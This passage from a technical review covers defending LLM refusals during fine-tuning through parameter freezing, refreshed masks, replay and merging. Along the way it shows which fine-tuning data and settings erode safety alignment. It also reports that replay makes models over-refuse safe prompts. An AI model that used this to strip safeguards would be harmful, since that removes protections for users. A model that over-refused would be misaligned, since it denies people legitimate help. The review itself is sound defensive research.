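The two-parameter model shows that the gap matters. Suppose the new task's loss is $-y+xy$. All three conditions hold, with $\gamma=1$ and $\varepsilon=0$. Training increases $y$, and the curvature of the task's loss bends the path towards negative $x$, with $x\approx -t^2/2$. This is the predicted drift into the steep direction, but it offsets the damage by cancelling the $0.5y^2$ term, so the protected loss grows only as $t^8/128$. If the new task's loss is $-y-xy$ instead, the drift is towards positive $x$ and adds to the damage.

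| New task's loss | Protected loss at $t=1$, nothing frozen | Protected loss at $t=1$, $x$ frozen |
|---|---|---|
| $-y+xy$ | 0.011 | 0.125 |
| $-y-xy$ | 0.76 | 0.125 |

Freezing $x$ makes the damage eleven times worse for one task and six times better for the other, and real tasks could behave either way. Springer and colleagues also give a version of the theorem in which the Fisher matrix changes during training. It requires $\gamma$ to exceed a constant that reflects how fast the steep directions rotate. This requirement rules out the example here, but the proof still has an error term of order $t^3$. Growth with $t^4$ is therefore plausible for some tasks, but the stated conditions don't guarantee it.

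### What a fixed freeze can and cannot prevent

Springer and colleagues also conclude that projecting updates away from the steep directions gives only temporary protection, because curvature will bend training back towards those directions unless the developer keeps updating the projection. Their drift theorem doesn't establish this, since it describes unconstrained training.

Suppose a developer removes the steep component from every update $u_s$, always using the projection from the starting point. The total movement in the starting subspace is then

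$$P\big(\theta(t)-\theta^*\big) = \sum_s P\,u_s = 0.$$

Training cannot enter a subspace the developer has blocked or change parameters the developer has frozen, however strongly the new task's loss curves. If the protected behaviour still gets worse, there are two possible reasons.

One possibility is that the Fisher matrix has changed, so the steep directions at the new parameters are not the blocked ones. In the two-parameter model, the steep direction initially lies along $x$. By the time $y$ reaches 2, it has rotated by 63 degrees and lies mostly along $y$. The other possibility is that the developer left out directions with low but nonzero curvature, and training moved a long way along them. Scoring more often would help with the first problem, but the second requires a larger mask.

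*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) gives some evidence that refusals can fail without unusual movement in the directions linked to safety. It tracks parameters during harmless fine-tuning and reports that they drift increasingly towards "danger" directions, while the safety directions remain unchanged. If so, blocking movement along the safety directions alone would have prevented little of the damage.

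Springer and colleagues give a limit on how quickly scores can go out of date. For each unit of distance that training moves the parameters, the steep subspace rotates by at most $2L_F/\Lambda$, where $L_F$ is the rate at which the Fisher matrix changes and $\Lambda$ is the gap between the lowest curvature inside the protected set and the highest outside it. Scores from the starting point should therefore stay valid longest when training moves the parameters only a little and there is a clear gap between important and unimportant directions. A mask that freezes the top 10% of parameters usually has no such gap at its cut-off, so parameters near the cut-off could swap ranks after a small movement.

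### What Springer and colleagues tested

Their experiments used two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct. They computed the Fisher matrix for each weight matrix from 100 safe responses, after compressing the gradients with random projections. A few directions held most of the curvature, as the theory requires.

They then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the models' responses to 520 harmful prompts from 1 (harmless) to 5. "Selected Alpaca" is a set of 100 ordinary-looking examples that other researchers had chosen for their tendency to weaken refusals.

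| Training data | Qwen, all parameters | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, all parameters | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Random Alpaca | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Selected Alpaca | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
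| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Explicitly harmful | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Each run has an overlap score, $\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$, calculated from the change in the weights and the original model's Fisher matrix. The score is twice the quadratic estimate of the damage. When all the parameters were trained, overlap was higher for bad advice and explicitly harmful data than for the harmless datasets. It did not clearly separate selected Alpaca from the harmless data, even though selected Alpaca raised LLaMA's harmfulness to 3.70. School mathematics also had low overlap, yet it made Qwen nearly as harmful as the bad advice did.

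Under LoRA, the overlap score did not track harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions, which would make the original Fisher matrix unreliable. If so, the scores went out of date during training, but they did not recompute the matrix afterwards to check.

None of these experiments tested the claims about drift. Springer and colleagues did not measure how movement or damage grew over time. They thought $\gamma$ would take too much computation for these models, though they recommend that practitioners estimate it before fine-tuning. The overlap score depends on the starting Fisher matrix, so the cases where it predicted harm are mild evidence that starting scores were still informative at the end of training.

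### Measuring importance again after fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues measured how important each weight matrix was for refusals before and after fine-tuning on harmless data. They used a model they had trained to refuse and 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals. For each weight matrix, they computed the empirical Fisher matrix and recorded its largest eigenvalue, the curvature in the steepest direction. They then fine-tuned the model on 100 Alpaca examples and repeated the measurement on the same prompts.

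The largest eigenvalue rose 11.2-fold in the output matrix of the last feed-forward layer and fell in the middle layers. In a similar comparison using science questions, it rose only 1.2-fold in the last layer. Importance for refusals therefore seems to have shifted towards the output after only 100 examples.

The lost refusals may have caused some of the increase, rather than resulted from it. In the one-parameter model of refusal used earlier, if the probability of refusing falls from 0.99 to 0.25, the empirical Fisher score rises about 5,600-fold, although the parameter's role hasn't changed. The full Fisher information rises only 19-fold. But a lower probability of refusing should raise the scores in every layer, so it doesn't explain why scores in the middle layers fell.

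Guo and colleagues also swapped activations between the original and fine-tuned models and concluded that the last layer controls whether the model refuses. This is weak support for their account because the model's state after the last layer almost completely determines its next token. Replacing that state would switch the response whichever layer had caused the damage. Reading out the intermediate states is more informative. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusing still grew through the middle and late layers, but the signal for complying appeared earlier and became stronger.

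This shift would be a problem for a mask with a single cut-off for the whole network, because scores from the original model would be too low for the last layers. A separate cut-off for each layer avoids that problem if the ranking of parameters within each layer stays the same. The largest eigenvalue of a matrix isn't enough to determine whether that ranking has changed.

### A mask that changes during training

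Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Importance is Not Static*, followed a mask through a whole fine-tuning run. Their method, Evolving Parameter Isolation, keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradient on the data the model is currently learning:

$$S_t = 0.99\,S_{t-1} + 0.01\,g_t^2.$$

Every 500 steps, the method rescales the averages in each layer to run from 0 to 1. It then freezes the top 1% of parameters across the network and unfreezes any that have dropped out of that group. The models learned mathematics, programming, logic, instruction following and conversation in sequence.

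Lin and colleagues compared each mask with the first one using the Jaccard index, the number of parameters in both masks divided by the number in either. If two masks of equal size share a fraction $s$ of their parameters, the index is $J=s/(2-s)$, so $s=2J/(1+J)$. The last column of the table gives $s$, calculated from their results for LLaMA-3-8B.

| Training completed | Jaccard index | Share of the first mask still frozen |
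|---|---|---|
| 25% | 78.3% | 88% |
| 50% | 62.1% | 77% |
| 75% | 51.4% | 68% |
| 100% | 44.7% | 62% |

Lin and colleagues state that training replaced more than half of the initially protected parameters, but the correct figure is about 38%. Two random masks of this size would share only 1% of their parameters, so the first and last masks still overlapped far more than expected by chance.

Much of the turnover may come from the change of task. The running average mainly covers roughly the last hundred steps, so the first mask reflects mathematics and the last reflects conversation. When Lin and colleagues compared masks for different tasks, mathematics and programming shared 47% of their parameters, mathematics and logic 59%, and programming and logic 44%. The first and last masks of the full run shared 62%, more than any of these pairs. The change of task could therefore account for all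 the turnover, even if the parameters that matter to each behaviour stayed the same. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to score the early and late models on the same data.

Turnover was greatest near the output, averaging 41% in layers 25 to 32, compared with 12% in layers 1 to 8. This resembles the pattern Guo and colleagues found for refusals, although later layers may also simply differ more between tasks.

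Refreshing the mask improved performance a little. The scores below average the five tasks on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Mask | LLaMA-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 7.68 | 8.21 |
| Static, with scores rescaled in each layer | 7.82 | 8.36 |
| Refreshed, without rescaling | 7.83 | 8.35 |
| Refreshed, with rescaling | 7.98 | 8.57 |

The full method beat the plain static mask by 0.30 points on LLaMA-3-8B, but about half of that came from rescaling. The difference is large compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was 0.03 to 0.04. The plain static mask also came from a different procedure, a short trial run on each task, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of refreshing.

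Adding a mask reduced forgetting more than refreshing the mask did. When LLaMA-3-8B learned the tasks in random order, it lost an average of 7.94% of its performance on each task with no mask, 5.14% with a static mask and 4.66% with the full method. These figures are hard to interpret because they include a loss of about 4% on conversation even with the full method, although conversation was learned last, so no later task could have caused forgetting.

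Lin and colleagues tested whether gradients on the current task carry information about earlier tasks. They added a little noise to a sample of parameters and measured the change in loss on an old task. The correlation between this change and their importance scores was between 0.72 and 0.75 at every stage of training. They did not report the same correlation for the original scores, which would have shown directly whether those scores had gone out of date.

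The experiments did not test refusals or any other behaviour outside the five training tasks. The method could backfire as a safeguard for refusals because it scores parameters on the new task. The mask would either never freeze a parameter that matters only for refusing, or release it at the next refresh.

### When the original scores may be good enough

Some methods work well without recomputing anything during fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues compute the rotated coordinates and mask for WSR-Tune once, on the original model, and keep them through three passes over the training data. Attack success on the Llama-2 models was still far lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. If importance had moved entirely to other coordinates, the mask should have done no better than a random one. But this is only indirect evidence that the scores stayed valid, because there was no random mask for comparison.

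*GradShield* (2026) also relies on the original model, but to filter training data. It estimates whether training on an example would push the parameters against the gradient of a safety score. In principle, this gradient should be recomputed at every stage of training. To save computation, the method instead uses the original model's gradient on a single safety example, which reportedly works well. However, filtering requires less precision from old gradients than masking does, because it needs only one overall comparison per example, whereas masking needs a reliable ranking of billions of parameters.

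A developer can also try to reduce drift instead of tracking it. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA and ASAM, a training method that favours flat regions of the loss, both limited the rise in curvature near the output. Both became less effective with more fine-tuning data.

### Refreshing scores on the protected behaviour

To track the importance of refusals, a developer has to compute the new scores on examples of refusing, not on the new task. A refresh could work as follows:

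1. Before fine-tuning, collect harmful prompts and store the original model's refusals.
2. Every few hundred steps, pause training and compute the current model's gradients on these pairs.
3. Combine the new scores with the old ones and rebuild the mask.
4. Resume training, applying the new mask to the optimiser's final updates.

The two-parameter model shows how much refreshing the scores can help when the developer freezes directions. Suppose training moves $y$ from 0 to 2 in $n$ equal stages, and the developer finds and blocks the steep direction again at the start of each stage. The final protected loss is $2/n^2$, which is 2 with only the original scores, 0.5 with one refresh and 0.02 with nine. Each refresh lets $x$ move to compensate for the next change in $y$.

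A mask over single parameters cannot do this. Once $y$ passes 1, its Fisher score, $y^2$, exceeds $x$'s score of 1, so a refreshed mask would freeze $y$ and release $x$. If the refresh came at exactly that point, the protected loss would stop at 0.125, but learning would also stop, halfway to the new task's target.

Refreshing the scores adds little computation if done infrequently. Scoring 128 examples takes about as many forward and backward passes as eight training steps with a batch size of 16, so one refresh every 500 steps adds around 1.6% to the computation, and one every 50 steps adds 16%. The actual increase is somewhat higher because squaring each example's gradient separately is slower than processing a batch. Keeping a running score for every parameter of an eight-billion-parameter model takes 32 GB at 32-bit precision.

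Lin and colleagues found that the exact refresh interval mattered little. The average score was 7.92 with a refresh every 100 steps, 7.98 with one every 500, 7.95 with one every 1,000 and 7.89 with one every 2,000. They attribute the slightly lower score at 100 steps than at 500 to parameters near the cut-off switching back and forth.

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) recalculate their scores between tasks. They fine-tuned chat models on medicine, law and programming in turn. Their method computes the empirical Fisher matrix of the LoRA parameters on 500 safety examples, keeps the directions that account for 90% of the total and removes most or all of each update's component along them. After each subject, it repeats the calculation on the updated model and merges the new directions with the old.

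Scoring took about 12 minutes for each of the three subjects, in a run that lasted nearly eight hours on two A100 processors. Projecting the updates made each step take 18% longer. After training on all three subjects, Llama-2-7B-Chat had a combined safety score of 85.2, compared with 91.4 originally and 43.6 after ordinary LoRA training. The method also includes extra safety training and a penalty on changes to the model's output, so this result doesn't show how much refreshing the scores contributed.

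SafeAnchor may not track drift closely, for two reasons. First, it trains on each subject for roughly 900 steps without a refresh, while Yitong Guo's group measured the shift towards the output after 100 examples. Second, the published algorithm starts a new LoRA adapter for each subject. The effect of one LoRA factor depends on the value of the other, so a direction that mattered in the old adapter may have a different effect in the new one.

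In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) protect a fixed set of directions in a model's activations but update the weight given to each one during fine-tuning. They studied guard models, which screen requests for harmful content before another model answers them. For several layers, they first find 32 directions in the original model's activations, chosen mainly to separate harmful from harmless prompts. During fine-tuning, a penalty discourages the activations from moving along these directions, and every 50 steps the method uses safety prompts to update each direction's weight in the penalty.

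Hossain and colleagues describe these weights as Fisher information, but they calculate

$$F_j = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\left(u_j^\top h(x;\theta)\right)^2\right],$$

where $u_j$ is a direction and $h$ the activation of the model in training. The formula contains no gradient. It measures how active the direction is, not how strongly the output depends on it.

On 20 harmful prompts, the refusal rate of the guard model Granite Guardian fell from 85% to zero after ordinary fine-tuning on 2,000 Alpaca examples, but only to 75% with the penalty. Refreshing the weights probably contributed little to this difference. The run lasted only about 190 steps at the stated batch size, enough for three refreshes, and Hossain and colleagues report no comparison with fixed weights. Their penalty also compares the activations with those of the original model at every step, which could explain the benefit by itself.

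### Re-scoring a model that has already changed

When the developer refreshes the scores, the model may already have lost some of the behaviour they are meant to protect. If the developer uses the current model to write new replies for the calibration data, some will comply with the harmful requests. The scores would then be high for parameters that matter for complying, and the mask would preserve the damage by freezing them.

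Stored refusals avoid that mistake, but the ones the model has lost would dominate the average score. In the one-parameter model, an example that the model now refuses with probability 0.01 has an empirical Fisher score nearly 10,000 times that of an example it still refuses with probability 0.99. A refreshed mask could then freeze the parameters behind the lost refusals at their damaged values and release the parameters that support the intact ones.

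The full Fisher information has a different weakness. In the one-parameter model, it is the same whether the model refuses 99% or 1% of the time, so a developer cannot tell from the score alone whether the behaviour has survived.

The safest course is to test the behaviour before recomputing the scores each time, and repair it if necessary. Guo, Wu and Yiu measure the refusal rate on 200 separate prompts after each subject. If it has fallen by more than 5% from its original level, they train for 200 steps on a mixture of safety examples and the current subject before computing new scores. They had to do this in 3 of 15 cases.

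Combining the old and new scores adds protection. With a mask, the simplest way is to keep every previously frozen parameter frozen and also freeze those with high new scores. Two 1% masks with a Jaccard index of 44.7%, as in Lin and colleagues' run, would together freeze 1.38% of the parameters. Repeated refreshes would gradually leave less of the model free to learn. SafeAnchor limits this effect by discarding the weakest of the merged directions, but that could remove protection for something that mattered in the original model.

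A developer who already runs refusal examples through the model during training can also use them more directly, by training on the stored refusals or penalising any change in the model's output on those prompts. Neither method requires a ranking of parameters that might go out of date. SafeAnchor penalises changes in output relative to the model at the end of the previous subject, so small losses could still accumulate from one subject to the next. Comparing with the original model would avoid this. The extra complexity of a refreshed mask would be worthwhile only if it preserved more refusals than these simpler methods with the same examples and computing time.

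## Results when the fine-tuning data is harmless

Several groups report that freezing part of a model preserves refusals when the new data is harmless. One group froze a band of whole layers, while others froze small sets of neurons or other units. By contrast, Wei and colleagues froze up to two thirds of a model's weights and got almost no protection once training used more than a handful of examples.

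### A band of middle layers

Safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT) freezes a run of consecutive layers and trains the rest. Shen Li, Liuyi Yao and others introduced it in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025). To find the layers to freeze, they gave chat models pairs of prompts and compared each layer's activations at the last position. In the middle layers, a gap appeared between pairs of two harmless prompts and pairs that mixed a harmless prompt with a malicious one. The pretrained versions showed no such gap, so Li, Yao and others attribute it to safety training. They could not check this for Phi-3 because Microsoft had not released a pretrained version.

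They then used a side effect of safety training to find the edges of the band. Chat models sometimes refuse harmless questions that contain an alarming word, such as how to kill a computer process. Multiplying the parameters of the safety layers by a factor slightly above 1 makes such refusals more common. If extending the band by one layer increases the refusals, the new layer belongs in it, but if they decrease, the new layer is probably weakening the effect.

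The table gives the resulting bands and the share of each model's layers that SPPFT freezes.

| Model | Frozen layers | Share of all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6 to 12 | 22% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 6 to 14 | 28% |
| Gemma-2B-it | 6 to 11 | 33% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 11 to 15 | 16% |

Li, Yao and others report that models trained this way gave far fewer harmful responses than fully fine-tuned ones, with similar task performance and less computation. In seminar slides on the paper, Baek lists its main limitations: few models, a small in-house dataset of 721 items, and no tests against strong and varied jailbreaks.

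The scaling test shows that these layers influence refusal, but not that training them is what destroys it. Evidence about their location is also mixed. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) compares models of the same architecture with and without safety training, and places refusal in the middle blocks and the feed-forward layers. Li, Su and colleagues could not reproduce the SPPFT band, and Guo and colleagues found that importance for refusals moved during fine-tuning towards the layers near the output, which SPPFT does not freeze.

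### Neurons and functional units

RSN-Tune works with much smaller units, individual neurons. It classes a neuron as a safety neuron only if removing it changes the model's output by more than a set threshold on every request in a collection of harmful requests. It then keeps these neurons separate from the ones that general ability depends on, so that learning a new task is less likely to overwrite them.

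The safety neurons made up less than 1% of all parameters, and those in the first several layers contributed most to refusals. The share is small partly because a neuron had to matter for every request to be selected. A neuron that matters for fraud but not for malware is excluded, and adding more requests can only shrink the set. The number of parameters involved in refusing is therefore probably larger.

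Each language also had its own safety neurons, with very little overlap. A developer who uses only English requests to choose which neurons to freeze may therefore leave refusals in Thai or Swahili almost unprotected.

Kim and colleagues' results with neuron freezing are less encouraging, since it preserved refusals much less well than freezing individual weights did.

Researchers at North Carolina State University freeze a larger share of the model, based on what they call the superficial safety alignment hypothesis. It holds that safety training mainly teaches a model to choose between fulfilling a request and refusing it, and that a few components are enough to make that choice. They sort the model's units by whether they matter mainly for safety, mainly for usefulness, for both or for neither. Freezing the safety-critical units and the most important of those that matter for both, about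 7.5% in total, reportedly let the model keep its refusals while it adapted to new tasks.

Masks that subtract general weights from safety weights leave any weights shared between the two open to change. Including mixed units avoids this weakness. But preserving the model's initial choice also preserves its errors. A perfect freeze would keep the loophole that Li, one of the researchers, describes in NC State's announcement of the work, where a model refuses to explain how to steal money but is more likely to help if the user says the money will help people.

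### Wei and colleagues' freezing test

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 10, 50 or 100 ordinary Alpaca examples while freezing the weights with the highest safety scores, which they had calculated with methods from pruning. As in their pruning experiments, they measured attack success by checking replies to 100 harmful prompts for stock refusal phrases.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
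|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.61% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.22% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.83% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.05% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.27% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

With 10 fine-tuning examples, freezing 67% of the weights cut attack success by more than half. With 100 examples, freezing the same share changed the outcome on five prompts out of a hundred, which could easily be due to chance. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism.

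Each frozen share in the table is a round percentage (10%, 20%, 30%, 50% or 70%) of the parameters in the weight matrices inside Llama-2-7B's layers, which contain 96.1% of the model's parameters. The remaining 3.9% consists almost entirely of the input and output embeddings, which apparently stayed trainable throughout. The output embeddings convert the model's final state into a choice of token, so training could have made refusals less likely by changing these embeddings. Even with the largest share frozen, about 2.2 billion parameters could still change.

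It is also uncertain whether the scores caused the improvement with 10 examples. AdamW moves each trainable parameter by a roughly similar amount per step, so freezing any 67% of them shortens the overall step by about 43%. Freezing a random 67% might therefore have preserved some refusals too. Wei and colleagues did not run that control or report how well the partly frozen models learned from the Alpaca examples.

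### Explaining the disagreement

The choice of model cannot be the whole explanation, because the SPPFT experiments also used Llama-2-7B-chat. Calibration is probably not the explanation either, because Wei and colleagues scored the weights on one part of AdvBench and tested on another, which should have favoured their mask.

A better explanation is how much damage the training would have done without a freeze. Take the one-parameter model of refusal from earlier, which starts with $\theta = 4.6$ and a 99% chance of refusing, and suppose that a freeze halves the change in $\theta$:

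| Change in $\theta$ without a freeze | Harmful answers without a freeze | Harmful answers with a freeze |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 60% | 11% |
| −15 | nearly 100% | 95% |

The freeze halves the change in both rows. It appears to do almost nothing in the second row because the change there is so large that half of it is still enough to end refusals.

Wei and colleagues' runs with 50 and 100 examples resemble the second row. Their 94% is far above the 16.1% that Qi and colleagues measured on the same model after a full pass over Alpaca, but part of that gap comes from how each group counted responses. Qi and colleagues counted only responses with the worst harmfulness score, while Wei and colleagues searched for refusal phrases and counted any response without one.

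The studies' results are more alike when the runs compared did similar damage with nothing frozen. Without freezing, attack success was 53% in Wei and colleagues' run with 10 examples and 54% in Kim and colleagues' run on a safety-trained Llama-2-7B. Freezing about half the weights gave partial protection in both, cutting attack success to 34% in Wei and colleagues' run and 18% in Kim and colleagues' run. Kim and colleagues trained for three passes over their data, so freezing can still help in a long run. The length of the run matters less than how far training pushes the model towards answering harmful requests, which depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the content of the examples as well as the number of steps.

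The content of the fine-tuning data probably matters because Alpaca's examples have much the same form as harmful requests. A user asks for instructions or an explanation, and the model provides them. Mathematics problems share less of that form, and labelling film reviews shares almost none.

The way the two studies scored weights may explain some of the remaining difference between 34% and 18%. Kim and colleagues ranked weights by the gradient of the refusal loss, while pruning scores tend to leave small weights trainable even where the gradient is steep. AdamW can change those small weights as much as large ones. The studies also used different prompts, which may contribute to the difference.

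The choice of frozen unit could also matter because a band of frozen layers may preserve a whole stage of processing, such as the recognition of malicious intent. Freezing 28% of Llama-2-7B-chat's layers leaves nine layers that compute exactly what they did before, given the same input, while freezing 48% of its weights in a scattered pattern still lets every layer's computation change. Even with a frozen band, training can change what enters the band and what later layers do with its output. A researcher could test this explanation by freezing layers 6 to 14 in Wei and colleagues' run with 100 examples. If attack success stayed near 94%, the severity of the training would be a likelier explanation than the choice of frozen unit.

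### EWC compared with replay and merging

A developer deciding whether to freeze parameters also needs to know how freezing compares with simpler ways of using the same safety examples. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) tested six continual-learning methods on the same model and tasks. These included EWC, which penalises changes to parameters that score as important, but not a hard freeze.

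They first trained the base Llama-2-7B model to refuse harmful requests, using 5,000 such requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that looked harmful. They then fine-tuned it with rank-8 LoRA on school mathematics (GSM8K), the sentiment of film reviews (SST2) or Python programming. Each run made three passes over 5,000 examples, or 10,000 for programming. In the poisoned runs, a tenth of the training examples were harmful requests with harmful answers.

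Besides EWC, they tested these methods:

- Learning without Forgetting (LwF) penalises changes to the model's last hidden state on the new task's own data. It needs no safety examples during fine-tuning.
- Dark Experience Replay (DER) stores harmful prompts and refusals together with the logits that the safe model produced on them, and penalises any departure from those logits.
- A-GEM computes the gradient on stored safety examples. Whenever an update would increase the loss on them, it removes the part of the update responsible.
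- Refresh Learning mixes stored examples into training. Before each step it also makes a small "unlearning" move, which changes parameters with high Fisher information least.
- MagMax merges models after training. For each parameter, it keeps whichever change was larger, the one from safety training or the one from the new task.

The table shows average attack success over three sets of harmful prompts, as judged by Llama-Guard-3-8B, followed by the score on the new task. A dash means Alssum and colleagues report no result. They also ran three existing defences on the poisoned data: SafeInstr, which mixes safety examples into training; Lisa, which also trains on safety data; and SafeLoRA, which adjusts the LoRA update using the difference between an aligned model and an unaligned one.

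| Method | Maths, harmless | Maths, poisoned | Sentiment, harmless | Sentiment, poisoned | Code, harmless | Code, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 76.7 / 22.4 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 78.3 / 94.5 | 46.4 / 20.7 | 86.9 / 20.1 |
| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | – | 1.6 / 92.2 | – | 8.7 / 8.5 | – |
| LwF | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 | 4.3 / 18.3 |
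| MagMax | 16.0 / 22.8 | – | 2.2 / 90.4 | – | 9.3 / 14.6 | – |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 16.6 / 20.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 15.0 / 94.6 | 0.4 / 20.7 | 6.8 / 17.7 |
| DER | 0.5 / 22.0 | 2.3 / 20.8 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 5.9 / 94.3 | 0.5 / 18.9 | 1.7 / 19.5 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 / 22.0 | – | 0.2 / 87.3 | – | 0.0 / 20.1 | – |
| SafeInstr | – | 5.8 / 21.4 | – | 6.4 / 94.7 | – | 7.2 / 19.5 |
| Lisa | 0.0 / 19.6 | 1.8 / 20.0 | – | 6.6 / 95.1 | – | 1.2 / 17.1 |
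| SafeLoRA | – | 24.4 / 23.0 | – | 72.4 / 94.7 | – | 35.5 / 18.3 |

On harmless data, EWC had the highest attack success of the six continual-learning methods on mathematics and the second highest on code. It tied for third lowest on sentiment, where even ordinary fine-tuning did little harm. The three methods that use stored safety examples kept attack success below 2% on every task. Alssum and colleagues tested only DER, A-GEM and LwF on the poisoned data, not EWC or MagMax.

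EWC's penalty looks too weak on mathematics and too strong on code. With EWC, the model learned mathematics almost as well as with ordinary fine-tuning but lost many of its refusals. When trained on code, it solved about 14 of HumanEval's 164 problems, compared with 34 after ordinary fine-tuning. Alssum and colleagues kept their training settings the same across tasks. If that included the penalty's strength, tuning it for each task would probably help.

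On code, tuning EWC's penalty would not bring it level with replay. DER, a replay method, had both lower attack success and a higher task score than EWC. A stronger penalty usually lowers both measures and a weaker one usually raises both, so EWC would still do worse than DER on at least one.

One set of LwF figures may be a copying error. LwF's attack success rates after fine-tuning on poisoned data match those after fine-tuning on harmless data to the decimal on all three tasks, and two of the three task scores also match. Separate training runs on different data would rarely agree so closely. When 20% of the mathematics data was harmful, LwF's attack success rate was 55.6%, while DER's was 3.5%. At 30%, the rates were 59.9% and 4.8%.

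### Why replay can do better, and where it does worse

EWC and replay can use the same safety examples, but EWC reduces them to one score per parameter before training starts. It then penalises movement away from the old values whether or not the movement affects refusals. DER checks the effect directly by adding this term to the loss:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim\mathcal B}\left[\lVert f_\theta(x)-z\rVert^2\right],$$

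where $\mathcal B$ is the set of stored examples, $z$ the safe model's logits on prompt $x$ and $f_\theta(x)$ the current model's. The gradient of this term always comes from the current parameters, so it cannot go out of date in the way that old importance scores can. It also takes account of interactions. If two parameter changes cancel each other's effect on a refusal, the logits stay the same and DER applies no penalty, whereas diagonal EWC penalises both changes.

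DER also moves the model back towards its earlier behaviour after damage has occurred. A-GEM only blocks updates that would increase the safety loss, and its guarantee is approximate because it relies on the slope of that loss at the current point. This may be why the two methods performed about equally well on harmless data but A-GEM did worse than DER on poisoned data, where the new examples keep training the model away from refusal.

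DER needs few stored examples. Alssum and colleagues stored 250 for mathematics and sentiment and 500 for code. When they stored only 50 for the poisoned mathematics data, the attack success rate with DER rose only from 2.3% to 3.5%. DER also worked on other models trained on the mathematics task. Attack success was 7.1% on Mistral-7B, compared with 83.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 4.0% on Gemma-2B, compared with 78.8%.

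Models trained with replay refuse more harmless requests. In the poisoned setting, DER's models refused 9% to 16% of prompts that sounded dangerous but were safe, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 1% to 3% with LwF. Some of these refusals may come from the original safety training, because DER preserves the safe model's behaviour, including its flaws. Alssum and colleagues do not report the refusal rate before fine-tuning, which would show whether this is so. Storing safe prompts alongside the harmful ones might reduce these refusals.

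Their setting also suits replay unusually well, because the stored examples came from the same dataset that had taught the model to refuse. A company that downloads a finished chat model rarely has that data, and Farn, Su and colleagues (2025) note in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* that substitutes are usually of lower quality. When Qi and colleagues earlier tried replay on models they had not aligned themselves, it only partly restored refusals. The company could have the original model write new refusals, as Wei and colleagues did for calibration, but it would also need good calibration data for a mask.

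Merging requires no safety examples. In the simplest version, a developer fine-tunes without restrictions and then averages the new weights with the old ones. Suppose the average keeps 70% of every change. If both losses are quadratic and the fine-tuned model is at the new task's optimum, averaging reduces the damage to the protected behaviour to $0.7^2 = 49\%$ of what it was and keeps $1-0.3^2 = 91\%$ of the improvement on the task. Scoring parameters to build a mask is worth the work only if the mask gives a better trade-off than this.

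More selective merging may do better still. *SafeMERGE* merges only the layers whose changes have moved away from safe behaviour, as measured by cosine similarity. It reports fewer harmful outputs than competing methods for Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct after training on mathematics and medical questions, with no significant loss of performance. Like SPPFT, it protects whole layers, but it chooses them after training, when the damage can be measured.

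### What to expect in practice

How much a freeze helps depends first on how much damage ordinary fine-tuning does. After gentle training on a narrow task, there may be little damage to prevent. Attack success was only 6.2% after training on film reviews, and Kim and colleagues found LoRA with no protection about as safe as their own method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When the damage is moderate, freezing the right weights can plausibly cut attack success by a third to a half, and sometimes more. When unrestricted training removes nearly all refusals, as in Wei and colleagues' longer runs, a freeze is unlikely to preserve them.

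A developer should therefore start by making the training gentler. Qi and colleagues identified high learning rates and small batches as causes of the safety loss. Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing language models, also blames too little gradient accumulation (adding up gradients over several batches before each update). It lists Llama 2, Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-3 among the affected models. Another easy step is to filter the data. Li and colleagues use the activations of safety-sensitive layers to find ordinary-looking examples that weaken refusals, and a developer can remove these before training.

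If attack success is still too high, the developer can test a mask against the following alternatives.

| Comparison run | What it tests |
|---|---|
| LoRA or a lower learning rate, with nothing frozen | Whether slower learning gives the same protection |
| A random mask of the same size within each matrix, or an equally long band of other layers | Whether the importance scores contribute anything |
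| An average of the original and fine-tuned weights | Whether shrinking every change equally works as well |
| DER, or plain mixing, with the calibration examples | Whether training on those examples works better than scoring with them |

Each run should reach about the same score on the new task. With 100 harmful prompts, an attack success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so detecting small differences between methods requires several hundred prompts and more than one training run. The developer should also count refusals of safe requests, since a model that refuses everything would have an attack success rate of zero.

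## Results when the data contains harmful examples

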